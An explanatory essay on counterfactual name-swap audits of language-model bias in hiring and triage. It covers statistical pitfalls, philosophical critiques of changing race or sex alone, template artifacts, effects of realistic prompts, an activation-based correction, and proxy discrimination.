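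They shuffle the group labels among the six versions of each profile and check whether the real group averages differ more than the shuffled ones. In four of their hiring experiments, the real averages did differ more. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and white men's names scored lowest each time. In two other experiments, scores varied more than repeated runs could explain, but no group was consistently ahead. Reactions to individual names could produce that pattern, although the estimates of random variation in those two experiments were unstable.

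### An added phrase against no phrase

Some audits add a description instead of replacing one, which creates a further problem. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested models on 352 children's emergency cases. They added a line of context to each case, such as the family's language, and compared the answers with and without it. They instructed the models to ignore such information.

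Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so random variation does not explain the changes in its answers. When the added line said that the family needed an interpreter, the model changed the urgency level in 25.85% of cases. Much of this effect probably comes from the presence of an extra line, since the level also changed in 19.03% of cases when the line said that the family spoke English and in 15.91% when it described the child as White.

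Subtracting one rate from the other does not solve the problem, because the two lines may push the model in opposite directions.

| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Net shift towards more urgent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | −9.4 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | +8.2 |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | −17.6 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | +13.1 |
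| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | −1.7 |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | −2.0 |

The lines about stable and unstable housing changed almost the same share of answers, about 18% to 19%, but their net shifts are about 31 points apart. Comparing only the rates of change would hide this difference. The lines about race also changed many answers, but their net shifts differ by only 0.3 points, or one child in 352. These comparisons are possible because Aljohani and colleagues report the directions of change separately. Directly comparing two added lines of the same form would be simpler and would also show how many individual children received different levels.

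They also tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained further on triage cases. Across all the added lines, it changed only 5.27% of its answers, compared with 16.02% for the original model. A model could get a low rate by ignoring the added line, so they also tried lines that should matter. When the added line described the child having a seizure, the retrained model raised the urgency every time.

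## Whether race or sex can be changed on its own

Suppose a model approves fewer applicants under Black names, even after an auditor has ruled out chance, wording and the quirks of individual names. People who call this racial discrimination usually define discrimination as worse treatment because of race, and take "because of race" to mean that the treatment would have been different if the person's race, and nothing else, had been different. They then argue that a swap test creates this situation, since the two inputs differ only in the cue for race.

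US courts reason in much the same way. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that it was sex discrimination for an employer to fire a man for being gay. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, quote the Court's test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

The justices disagreed, however, about what changing one thing meant. The majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An auditor who changes the sex in "he lives with his husband" has to choose between "she lives with her husband", which matches the majority's comparison, and "she lives with her wife", which matches the dissenters'.

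Several philosophers and legal scholars think the difficulty extends well beyond such cases. They argue that race and sex, by their nature, cannot change while everything else stays the same.

### Race and freckles

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) starts from constructivism, the view that racial categories come from history, including slavery, colonisation and segregation, rather than from biology. On this view, skin colour and names mark people as members of a category, but the category consists of social relations and meanings.

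If so, she argues, two candidates with the same credentials differ in more than race. Suppose a researcher gives a Black tester and a white tester each a high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have produced large differences in average school quality between Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the Black tester a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but that might lead the employer to make other assumptions. Diplomas from an integrated school would look unusual in a city with few such schools. Whichever diplomas the researcher chooses, the choice depends on knowing how race works in that city.

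Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this term for words such as "coward" and "brutality", which both describe and judge. If a police officer arrests someone because he hates freckles, the arrest would not have happened without the freckles, so the "because of" test gives the same result as it would for race. The arrest is irrational and unfair, but freckles do not shape where people live or which schools they attend, and no country needs a law against freckle discrimination. In her view, whether an arrest is racial discrimination depends on the social meaning of race and a moral judgement about what people are owed in light of it, and a measured effect cannot supply either.

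One of her examples comes from a lawsuit over Harvard admissions. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that an Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if the university had treated him as white, and more than a 95% chance if it had treated him as African-American. Even if these figures are right, they do not settle whether the policy wrongs anyone.

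Kohler-Hausmann still accepts résumé experiments as evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with the listed credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race.

The freckles example shows that a difference in treatment is not enough for discrimination, but not that auditors can do without the test. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that a person's claim of racial discrimination would be much weaker if the employer would have treated them the same way had they been of another race. Auditors rarely have to establish why race matters, because the law already protects it. The objection therefore does not invalidate the measurement, but an auditor who uses it to judge whether a model discriminates is relying on a moral or legal premise and should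 state that premise.

### Modularity

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a more technical objection to causal models, using a well-known example from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female ones. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women were more likely to apply to departments with many applicants per place.

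A causal model of these admissions has two equations, where $S$ is the applicant's sex, $D$ the department and $A$ the admission decision:

$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D).$$

Sex affects admission directly and also through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect in mathematics, a researcher fixes the department and changes only the sex on the form, which gives

$$g(\text{male}, \text{maths}) - g(\text{female}, \text{maths}).$$

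The calculation for this attribute swap assumes modularity, meaning that each equation describes a separate mechanism and could be altered without disturbing the other. Fixing the department overrides the first equation, but the second must stay the same and "sex" must keep its meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption with an analogy to religion. A modular model could treat being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. In that model, a researcher could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday synagogue services for every Catholic without changing the category "Catholic" or its other effects. But Mass and the papacy are part of what Catholicism is, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal. Hydrogen atoms are likewise part of what a water molecule is, and removing one leaves something other than water.

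They argue that the same holds for sex as a social status. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. If these facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, a model cannot represent them as separate effects that can be removed while "sex" stays the same.

This is a serious problem for predictions about a different society, such as how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics. Kusner and colleagues' method also depends heavily on modularity, because it recalculates a person's whole record under a different race or sex. A swap test assumes much less, because an auditor who edits one application leaves society unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that an individual can depart from the pattern, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does.

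A problem of interpretation does carry over to swap tests. Anyone who reads a woman's application to study mathematics knows that the subject is mostly male. Keeping the department the same makes the two forms alike, but the reader still knows this.

### Changing a perception

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin had already proposed a way around the problem in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). They ask what would happen if the decision-maker perceived the applicant's race differently, rather than what would happen if the race itself changed. The applicant's schooling and work history came before that perception, so a researcher can hold them equal. This approach fits résumé experiments well, and it makes employers answerable only for their own decisions.

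Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race also changes how one perceives everything else about them. They imagine a society that believes in witches and officially classifies anyone who weighs less than a duck as one. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. In one version she has warts and a pointed hat. If viewers used the warts and hat only to infer her weight, they would see the same action in both versions. More plausibly, they see a witch casting a spell in the version with the warts and hat, and a woman talking to herself in the other.

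Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a prosecutor who reads the files of a Black arrestee and a white arrestee. A researcher could make the files alike by placing both arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. But that makes the Black arrestee "expected" there and the white arrestee "unexpected", so equalising one feature creates a difference in another. They conclude that researchers have to decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment and defend that decision openly, not that such experiments are pointless.

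This is a good reason to doubt that any experiment isolates the perception of race alone, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a difference that a swap reveals. If an employer values a diploma less because the name above it sounds Black, that is one way the name harms the applicant, and the swap correctly counts it. Disparate treatment includes decisions based on generalisations, so an auditor testing for it does not need to separate dislike of the name from a harsher reading of the diploma.

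The 2024 argument is a bigger problem for null results, because equal treatment of the two arrestees could mean either that race made no difference or that the prosecutor held race against one and the surprising location against the other.

### Changing a part or a signal

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow's *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) instead treats race as a collection of components, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name. Nobody can change all of these components together, but a researcher can change one and measure its effect.

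This proposal is attractively modest, but it leaves two things unexplained. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the components of race get their meaning from one another, so changing one may alter the effects of the others. Weinberger adds that calling a name part of race does not explain how researchers choose names. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept only names from which employers would infer an applicant's race, which suggests that a name matters as a signal.

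In Weinberger's account, a category $C$, such as race, affects an outcome $Y$ through a signal $S$. The experimenter cannot change $C$ but can set $S$ to the value it would normally have if $C$ were different. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Being authentic is different from being labeled authentic, even though society decides that authenticity is valuable.

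Mossé and colleagues object that this works only if names, colleges and neighbourhoods are all signals of race and none of them is part of it, which the critics deny. For an auditor, this dispute matters much less than the choice of which other features to edit along with the name, because the edit to the name is the same whether it is a part of race or a signal of it.

Weinberger acknowledges that changing the name alone will not work if the employer can still infer the applicant's race from a college or neighbourhood. In other cases, almost everything about a person can signal race or sex. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. This does not prove that Clinton's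 sex did her no harm, because people interpret a man's smile differently. A fairer test might have the man smile less, but there is no obvious point at which to stop making such changes. Weinberger accepts that in such cases the question of what sex caused may have no clear answer.

Race or sex is much easier to change on its own in a résumé, because a résumé contains few signals of either and the auditor can see all of them. A long conversation with a chatbot is closer to the cases in the debate over whether such a change is possible.

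### Race as a coarser description

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the constructivist view and the causal test. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, "crimson" and "red" are not rival causes, because crimson is a shade of red. Turning a red object blue also changes its exact shade, but we can still say that redness makes the bird peck.

One proposal is that race is related to a person's appearance, ancestry, name and education roughly as red is related to crimson. It uses two causal models, one containing the detailed facts and the other containing race, and a rule that maps combinations of facts to a race. Modularity has to hold only within each model, so a change of name can also be a change of race without contradiction.

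This solution requires what Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency. All the detailed changes that amount to the same change of race must have about the same effect. If the bird pecked at scarlet objects and ignored crimson ones, "red" would be a poor explanation of its behaviour. On a résumé, replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" and replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, would both change the race that a reader is likely to infer. If the two edits have very different effects, there is no single effect of race to report. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race meets this condition.

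Auditors can test whether different cues for race have the same effect on a language model. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since Claude 2.0 responded more strongly to stated race than to names. But the names may have been weaker signals of race, and Harvard and Howard differ in prestige as well as in the racial makeup of their students. A fair test would need several cues from which the model infers race equally well. If their effects still differed, the auditor would have to report a separate result for each cue.

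### Must everything else be equal?

All these replies try to make sense of changing race while keeping everything else the same. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that researchers don't have to do this. One example is a French experiment that compared two job applicants of Senegalese origin, one apparently Muslim and the other apparently Christian. Keeping origin fixed isolated the effect of religion. But the French debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and neither group appeared in the experiment.

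Let $y(r, v)$ be the decision about an applicant of race $r$ with other features $v$. An all-else-equal comparison uses the same $v$ for both races. Leavitt shows that one can also let $v$ vary with race as it does in society. For white and Black applicants, the average effect is then

$$\sum_v p_W(v)\,y(W, v) - \sum_v p_B(v)\,y(B, v),$$

where $p_W(v)$ and $p_B(v)$ are the shares of each group with features $v$. A researcher can also fix some features and let others vary. A suitably randomised experiment can estimate any of these effects.

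A study's conclusion can depend on whether traits associated with race or sex vary with them. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but showed no preference when those traits were equal.

Leavitt also answers the complaint that swaps create strange people. The argument is that who counts as Black or white depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white person with a record typical of Black people is still white, and is "atypical, not ill-defined". Constructivists who think that more than descent makes someone Black or white will not accept this premise. If the features allowed to vary, $v$, include work experience, the result will include differences that an employer may be entitled to consider, and the auditor has to justify leaving them in.

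### What an edited résumé stands for

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply the critique to machine learning in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They argue that social categories often cannot be changed in the way counterfactual statements require, so there may be no proper way to judge whether a statement such as "the model would have approved her if she had been white" is true.

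An auditor can edit a text and get the model's decision on each version. The statement "The model approved this résumé under the name Emily and rejected it under Lakisha" is true or false regardless of what race is, but whom the edited résumé represents remains an open question.

Mossé and colleagues suggest treating a résumé as representing everyone who could have submitted it. Changing the name changes the racial make-up of that set. The new set may be small and unusual, or empty. An unusual set can still be worth testing. Few Black students may have attended a mostly white school, for example, but an auditor may reasonably hold that they deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates. However, finding no difference for them is weak evidence about applicants with more typical records.

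A hard case shows why this matters. Two identical résumés list membership of a Black students' association, one under the name Lakisha and the other under the name Emily. Suppose that 95% of applicants called Lakisha and 5% of those called Emily are Black. Suppose also that 20% of Black applicants list the association, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. The probability that an Emily who lists it is Black is then

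$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.002} \approx 0.84.$$

An applicant named Lakisha who lists this item on her résumé has an almost 100% probability of being Black. The auditor meant to compare a Black applicant with a white one, but most people with the edited résumé would be Black women named Emily.

A hypothetical model infers race in this way and discriminates. Its approval rate falls linearly from 65% for applicants it assigns a 0% probability of being Black to 55% for those it assigns a 100% probability. For comparison, the auditor also tests a version of the application that lists a photography society, which gives no information about race.

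| | Photography society | Black students' association |
|---|---|---|
| **Emily** | 64.5% | 56.6% |
| **Lakisha** | 55.5% | 55.0% |

Changing the name produces an approval gap of 9.0 points with the photography society but only 1.6 points with the Black students' association, although the model follows the same rule in both cases. An auditor who tested only the second pair might conclude that the model hardly responds to race. Leavitt's alternative avoids this mistake by letting membership vary with the name. If it varies as it does among these invented applicants, average approval is 64.4% for Emily and 55.4% for Lakisha, again a gap of 9.0 points.

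Testing all four versions also helps to explain the model's behaviour. Here the association lowers Emily's score by 7.9 points and Lakisha's by only 0.5, because it gives the model much more information about Emily's race. If the model penalised the association itself, perhaps for being political, both scores would fall by about the same amount. If the model treated membership as a sign of open-mindedness in a white student and of militancy in a Black one, the line would raise Emily's score and lower Lakisha's. The same words would then mean different things under the two names, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann predict.

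That last pattern is disparate treatment on an ordinary understanding, because the model would be rewarding one group and penalising the other for the same activity. That conclusion assumes that membership should count equally for both groups. Someone might reply that joining the association shows something different about a white student. Most people would probably reject that as a reason to prefer her for a job, but that is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the approval rates.

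A model that penalised the association equally under both names would raise a harder problem, because a name swap would not detect the penalty. The penalty is a matter of disparate impact if membership is merely correlated with being Black, but it penalises applicants for their race if belonging to such associations is part of what being Black means on an American campus. Kohler-Hausmann rejects any distinction between these two kinds of discrimination that depends on separating race from its correlates. An auditor can see that the penalty falls almost entirely on Black applicants without accepting this view.

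## Whether the test resembles real use

Even when a swapped application describes a plausible person, the test may not resemble anything the model would meet in use. It may contain a sentence nobody would write, which can create a difference between groups that ordinary text would not produce. The impossible patients that some swaps create are an extreme example. Even if the sentence is ordinary, the prompt may leave out information a working system would receive, such as the employer's name, a description of the company or a limit on the number of interviews. Leaving this out can hide a difference that appears in use.

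### Sentences nobody would write

Many bias tests use templates, which are sentences with a blank for the name of a group. In "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", for example, the auditor fills the blank with "Black", "Asian" or "White". American writers often mention a person's race when the person is not White and leave it out when the person is, much as people write "female CEO" for a woman but plain "CEO" for a man. Linguists call the stated category "marked" and the assumed one "unmarked".

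Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, tested whether this habit distorts audits. They filled three sets of templates with words for six racial groups. The first set produced 3,300 sentences on topics such as heritage and culture, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. The second produced 5,555 short descriptions of people, and the third produced 48,840 neutral job descriptions adapted from Wikipedia. They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families on 11,855 other sentences to label text as positive, neutral or negative, then had the models label the filled templates.

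Each group's score was the rate at which a model wrongly labelled positive or neutral sentences as negative, minus the average rate for all six groups. In the first set, most models made this mistake significantly more often than average when the sentence contained the word "White". Every model also wrongly labelled these sentences as positive less often than average. Some models also wrongly labelled sentences about African Americans and Asians as negative more often than average, but by a smaller margin.

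The spread between the highest and lowest group, averaged over the three sets, ranged from 2 points for Llama 3 8B to 21 points for Llama 2 13B. The White group was either highest or lowest in 58% of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. For wrongly positive labels, it was highest or lowest every time. A second experiment, which prompted six models without training them on the task, found a similar but noisier pattern.

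Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are hostile to White people. They suggest that the models make more errors on sentences that spell out "White" because such sentences are rare in the training text. If so, the same pattern should appear for other groups whose identity usually goes unstated. It did for heterosexual people and for men, though the result for men was less often statistically significant. A direct test would require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often, which they leave to future work.

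Another possible explanation is that a model labels "a splendid show of White heritage" negative because of what such phrases usually mean. People do write "White" explicitly when they discuss racism, and this sentence could well come from a white nationalist. The job descriptions have no such overtones, and for them the excess of negative labels for White people was close to zero in the OPT, Llama 3 and Mistral models. But all the models still gave these sentences fewer positive labels, which fits the original explanation better. Under either explanation, the test reveals little about how the models treat White people in ordinary text, where their race usually goes unstated.

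The problem may be shrinking, since Llama 3 8B, the newest model they trained, had the smallest spread. But it also affects how to interpret audits that state race outright. In Tamkin and colleagues' questions, for example, the explicit word "white" may explain some of Claude 2.0's preference for non-White people. Names avoid this problem because texts about White people normally contain their names, which may partly explain why names affected Claude 2.0's answers less.

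Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version that mentions no race. An auditor could then see whether "a White CEO" gets a worse result than "a CEO". However, "a CEO" does not refer only to White CEOs, so the comparison only roughly corrects the distortion.

### What the prompt leaves out

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied the context that simple tests leave out. They took more than 100 real information technology résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. In the simple setting, the prompt contained little else. In the realistic settings, they added the company's name, sometimes the job's location, and several hundred words about company culture from the public careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir.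 Some prompts also limited interviews to 10 of more than 200 applicants.

The table shows the results when they added Meta's text and asked for a bare "yes" or "no". The figures come from their published approval rates, averaged over four versions of the prompt. Positive gaps favour Black candidates.

| Model | Approved, simple | Gap (points) | Approved, Meta | Gap (points) | Gap in log odds, simple → Meta |
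|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 68% | 8.9 | 0.08 → 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 49% | 8.4 | 0.03 → 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 59% | 6.6 | 0.06 → 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 | 0.17 → 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 | −0.05 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 | 0.07 → 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 | 0.10 → 0.13 |

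Models that had looked nearly neutral now favoured Black candidates by up to 12 points. They also favoured women, usually by less.

Part of the change is arithmetic, because a model that approves 95% of candidates has few borderline decisions for a preference to affect. Measured in log odds, which adjust for this, Gemma 2's preference hardly grew, so its larger gap may only reflect a stricter standard. The other six models' preferences did grow. If Mistral's preference had stayed at 0.17, its gap at a 40% approval rate would have been about 4 points instead of 11.6.

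Every prompt, including the simple ones, contained one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, forbade discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. The third told the model to check whether a missing requirement was necessary or might exclude some groups unfairly. The fourth explained at length why favouring anyone by race, in either direction, is unfair.

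None of the instructions worked reliably with Meta's text. Averaged over the seven models, the race gap ranged from 6.4 to 8.4 points across the instructions and was largest under the fourth. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under the second and 14.9 under the third. Because Karvonen and Marks always included an instruction, their results do not show whether the company text would produce the same gaps without one.

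They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting those statements left the gaps in the three commercial models about the same. They do not describe a test that adds an equally long but irrelevant passage, so the cause could be the content of the company text, its length, or the higher standard that a famous employer implies. Realistic material does not always have this effect. Gao and colleagues also used real job advertisements and found race gaps of about 3 points at most.

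Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the gap under Meta's text to 0.2 points for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. With the strict selection rule added, the gaps were 7.2 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o now approved so few people that a gap of 4.6 points was a large relative difference. Under the third instruction, it approved 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.5. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models on anonymised résumés, asking for a rationale made some models more biased and others less, so an auditor cannot assume that it reduces bias.

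Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams because her government IT experience was transferable, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was in government. Some of the 63 changes were probably random, with no influence of race or sex to disclose. But the overall gap was 10 to 11 points, so identity must have influenced some of them.

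### Colleges and an internal correction

The gap persisted without names. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. With Meta's text in the prompt, all four open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, by 2.3 points for Gemma 2 27B and by 7.6 for both Mistral and Gemma 3 12B. A college also signals prestige, region and sometimes sex, since Morehouse admits only men. Prestige is an unlikely explanation, because Georgetown and Emory usually rank higher.

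Better evidence that race was involved comes from a correction inside the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on artificial decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' set, recorded the average activations for Black and for White people, and took the difference between the averages, rescaled, as the direction that represents race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. Then, while the model judged résumés, they changed each activation $v$ to

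$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d,$$

where $u_d$ is the direction for race or sex, $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along it, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every activation sits at the midpoint in both directions, and the rest of its content stays largely as it was.

The correction brought the average gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Some gaps under individual instructions remained larger, up to 5.4 points in favour of women for Gemma 3 12B. The correction also shrank the college gaps, although it had never used colleges, which suggests the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

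As a side effect, the correction lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma 3 12B's approval rate with Meta's text from 53% to 67%. Raising the rate for White candidates to match that for Black candidates would have added only about 5 points, so the correction changed more than the treatment of race. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of GPT-4o or Claude do not have.

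### The wording of the job advertisement

Karvonen and Marks found that context changed the size of the gap but rarely its direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether the wording of an advertisement can change both. They asked six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate.

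Half of the 40 advertisements in the gender experiment used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women scored 0.13 points lower than men with the competitive wording and 0.42 points higher with the supportive wording. This reversal is less certain than the overall shift towards women, because the 0.13-point gap is small and the researchers tested how each sex's scores changed between wordings, not the gap between the sexes. The job titles also differed, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator". When the researchers removed the titles, women still gained 0.69 points from the supportive wording and men only 0.28, but the descriptions may still have revealed the kind of job.

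For race, they wrote two versions of 20 advertisements with the same titles. One version promised equal opportunity and fair evaluation, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Black candidates' advantage over White candidates fell from 1.29 points to 0.09. On average, no group scored below White candidates, but in Mistral the direction reversed, and non-White candidates scored 1.27 points lower than White candidates under the cultural-fit wording.

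These scores are not hiring decisions. A careers adviser might reasonably give a Black candidate a stronger recommendation for an employer that welcomes minority applicants and a weaker one for an employer that wants people to blend in. The candidates were also unrealistic, because the prompt gave only their race or sex and stated that no other background was available. A model may give that one fact far more weight than it would if it saw a full résumé. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that this probably enlarged the effects.

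### Prompts as a sample

A swap result holds for the kind of prompt the auditor tested. To say something about a deployed system, the auditor needs to know which contexts it meets and how often. If $\Delta(c)$ is the net gap in context $c$ and $p(c)$ is the share of real decisions made in that context, the overall gap is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \sum_c p(c)\,\Delta(c).$$

Suppose that 90% of the employers using Mistral wrote prompts like the simple one, with a gap of 1.9 points, and 10% wrote prompts like Meta's, with a gap of 11.6. The average gap would be 2.9 points. Applicants to the second group of employers would still face a gap of 11.6 points, so the auditor should report the spread as well as the average.

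Like the choice of names, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty that testing more résumés cannot remove. Mistral's race gaps under the four instructions had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the gap varied as much across the prompts employers write, the choice of prompt alone would give a single-prompt audit a standard error of about 5 points. With 25 randomly chosen prompts, that error would be about 1 point.

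Prompts without context can overstate bias as well as hide it. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five models choose "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". When the models saw only these sentences, their choices followed gender stereotypes. When the researchers first added a sentence that gave the customer's pronoun but revealed nothing about the mechanic, the link with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that measured bias in 13 models also shifted with details such as the place and year in the prompt.

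Some findings hold when the prompt changes. Bone and colleagues repeated their hiring experiment by asking for a rating of one applicant instead of a choice between two, and later training again made the models less favourable to older applicants. This makes the result more credible, though two prompts by the same researchers are a small sample of the ways employers might ask a model to assess applicants.

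### In defence of simple prompts

In a swap test, a long prompt isolates the effect of the name as well as a short one does, even though more things can influence the answer, because both versions share the same surrounding text. But a long prompt makes it harder to explain why the effect is large in one setting and small in another, since any of several hundred added words could be responsible.

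Simple prompts cost little to run, other researchers can repeat them exactly, and many models can be tested on the same task. They can also help locate a mechanism. Karvonen and Marks found their directions for race and sex with short artificial questions, and the resulting correction worked on real résumés. But a small gap in a simple prompt is poor evidence of a small gap in real use, especially when the model approves nearly everyone. A sensible audit would start with the simple prompt and add the company text, the selection rule and the request for reasons one at a time, then together.

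A sample of prompts from the deployed system would supply the weights $p(c)$, which no invented set of prompts can. It would include the instructions employers write and the applications they receive, and would show how many decisions are close enough for a name to change the outcome. Using real prompts might also make the test harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users' names, which drew on real messages, shows that a company can run tests based on real use on a large scale.

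The main drawback of using real prompts is that usually only the operator has them, and they contain applicants' personal details, so outsiders can rarely check or repeat the audit. Real documents are also harder to edit, because someone's sex or background may appear in an email address, a club membership and a reference as well as in the name. A random sample will include few cases from rare contexts, including some where the model could do great harm, so the auditor has to add more of them deliberately and reweight the results. The sample also goes out of date when the operator changes the model or its instructions.

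A realistic test of one product would also reveal little about another. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender stereotypes with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. Of seven models, the one that was least biased on the standard tests was also least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. Results from the writing tasks mostly did not agree with one another either. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an employer would be unwise to rely on an audit of someone else's application when it can test its own prompts.

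## Proxies that a swap leaves in place

Even an audit that uses an employer's own prompts and real applications changes only the cue, leaving any proxies for the attribute in place. A model that relies on such a proxy can reject most of a group without the name affecting its decisions.

### A rule that ignores names

In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool accepts every applicant who belongs to a certain club and rejects everyone else. In group A, 60% of applicants are members, compared with 20% in group B. An auditor takes 1,000 applications from each group and submits each one twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. The tool accepts 800 of the 2,000 applications under both names and rejects the other 1,200 under both. The flip rate and the net gap are therefore zero, and there are no discordant pairs for McNemar's test to analyse.

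Yet the tool has accepted 600 people from group A and 200 from group B. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. US regulators become concerned when the ratio falls below 0.8. Testing more names or applications would not help the auditor, because changing the name cannot change any of these decisions.

A little algebra shows what the swap misses. Let $f(x, a)$ be the decision on an application with contents $x$ and a name from group $a$, and let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the shares of each group's applications that have those contents. The difference between the two selection rates, $s_A - s_B$, is then

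$$\sum_x p_B(x)\,[f(x,A) - f(x,B)] \;+\; \sum_x [p_A(x) - p_B(x)]\,f(x,A).$$

The first sum is the average effect of swapping the names on group B's applications. The second comes from differences in what the two groups' applications contain. For the club rule, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A name swap estimates only the first sum. Economists call this split an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and have long used it to study pay gaps.

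*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the best-known American case on the subject, involved similar numbers. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, a ratio of 0.35. The company could have applied the rule in the same way whatever an applicant's name was. The Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power because the company had not shown that having a diploma was related to doing the jobs well.

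### Swapping the proxy

An auditor who suspects that the club is a proxy can edit the membership instead of the name. Adding the club to the 1,200 applications that lack it and deleting it from the 800 that have it would reverse every decision, for a flip rate of 100%. Karvonen and Marks did something similar with college alumni networks.

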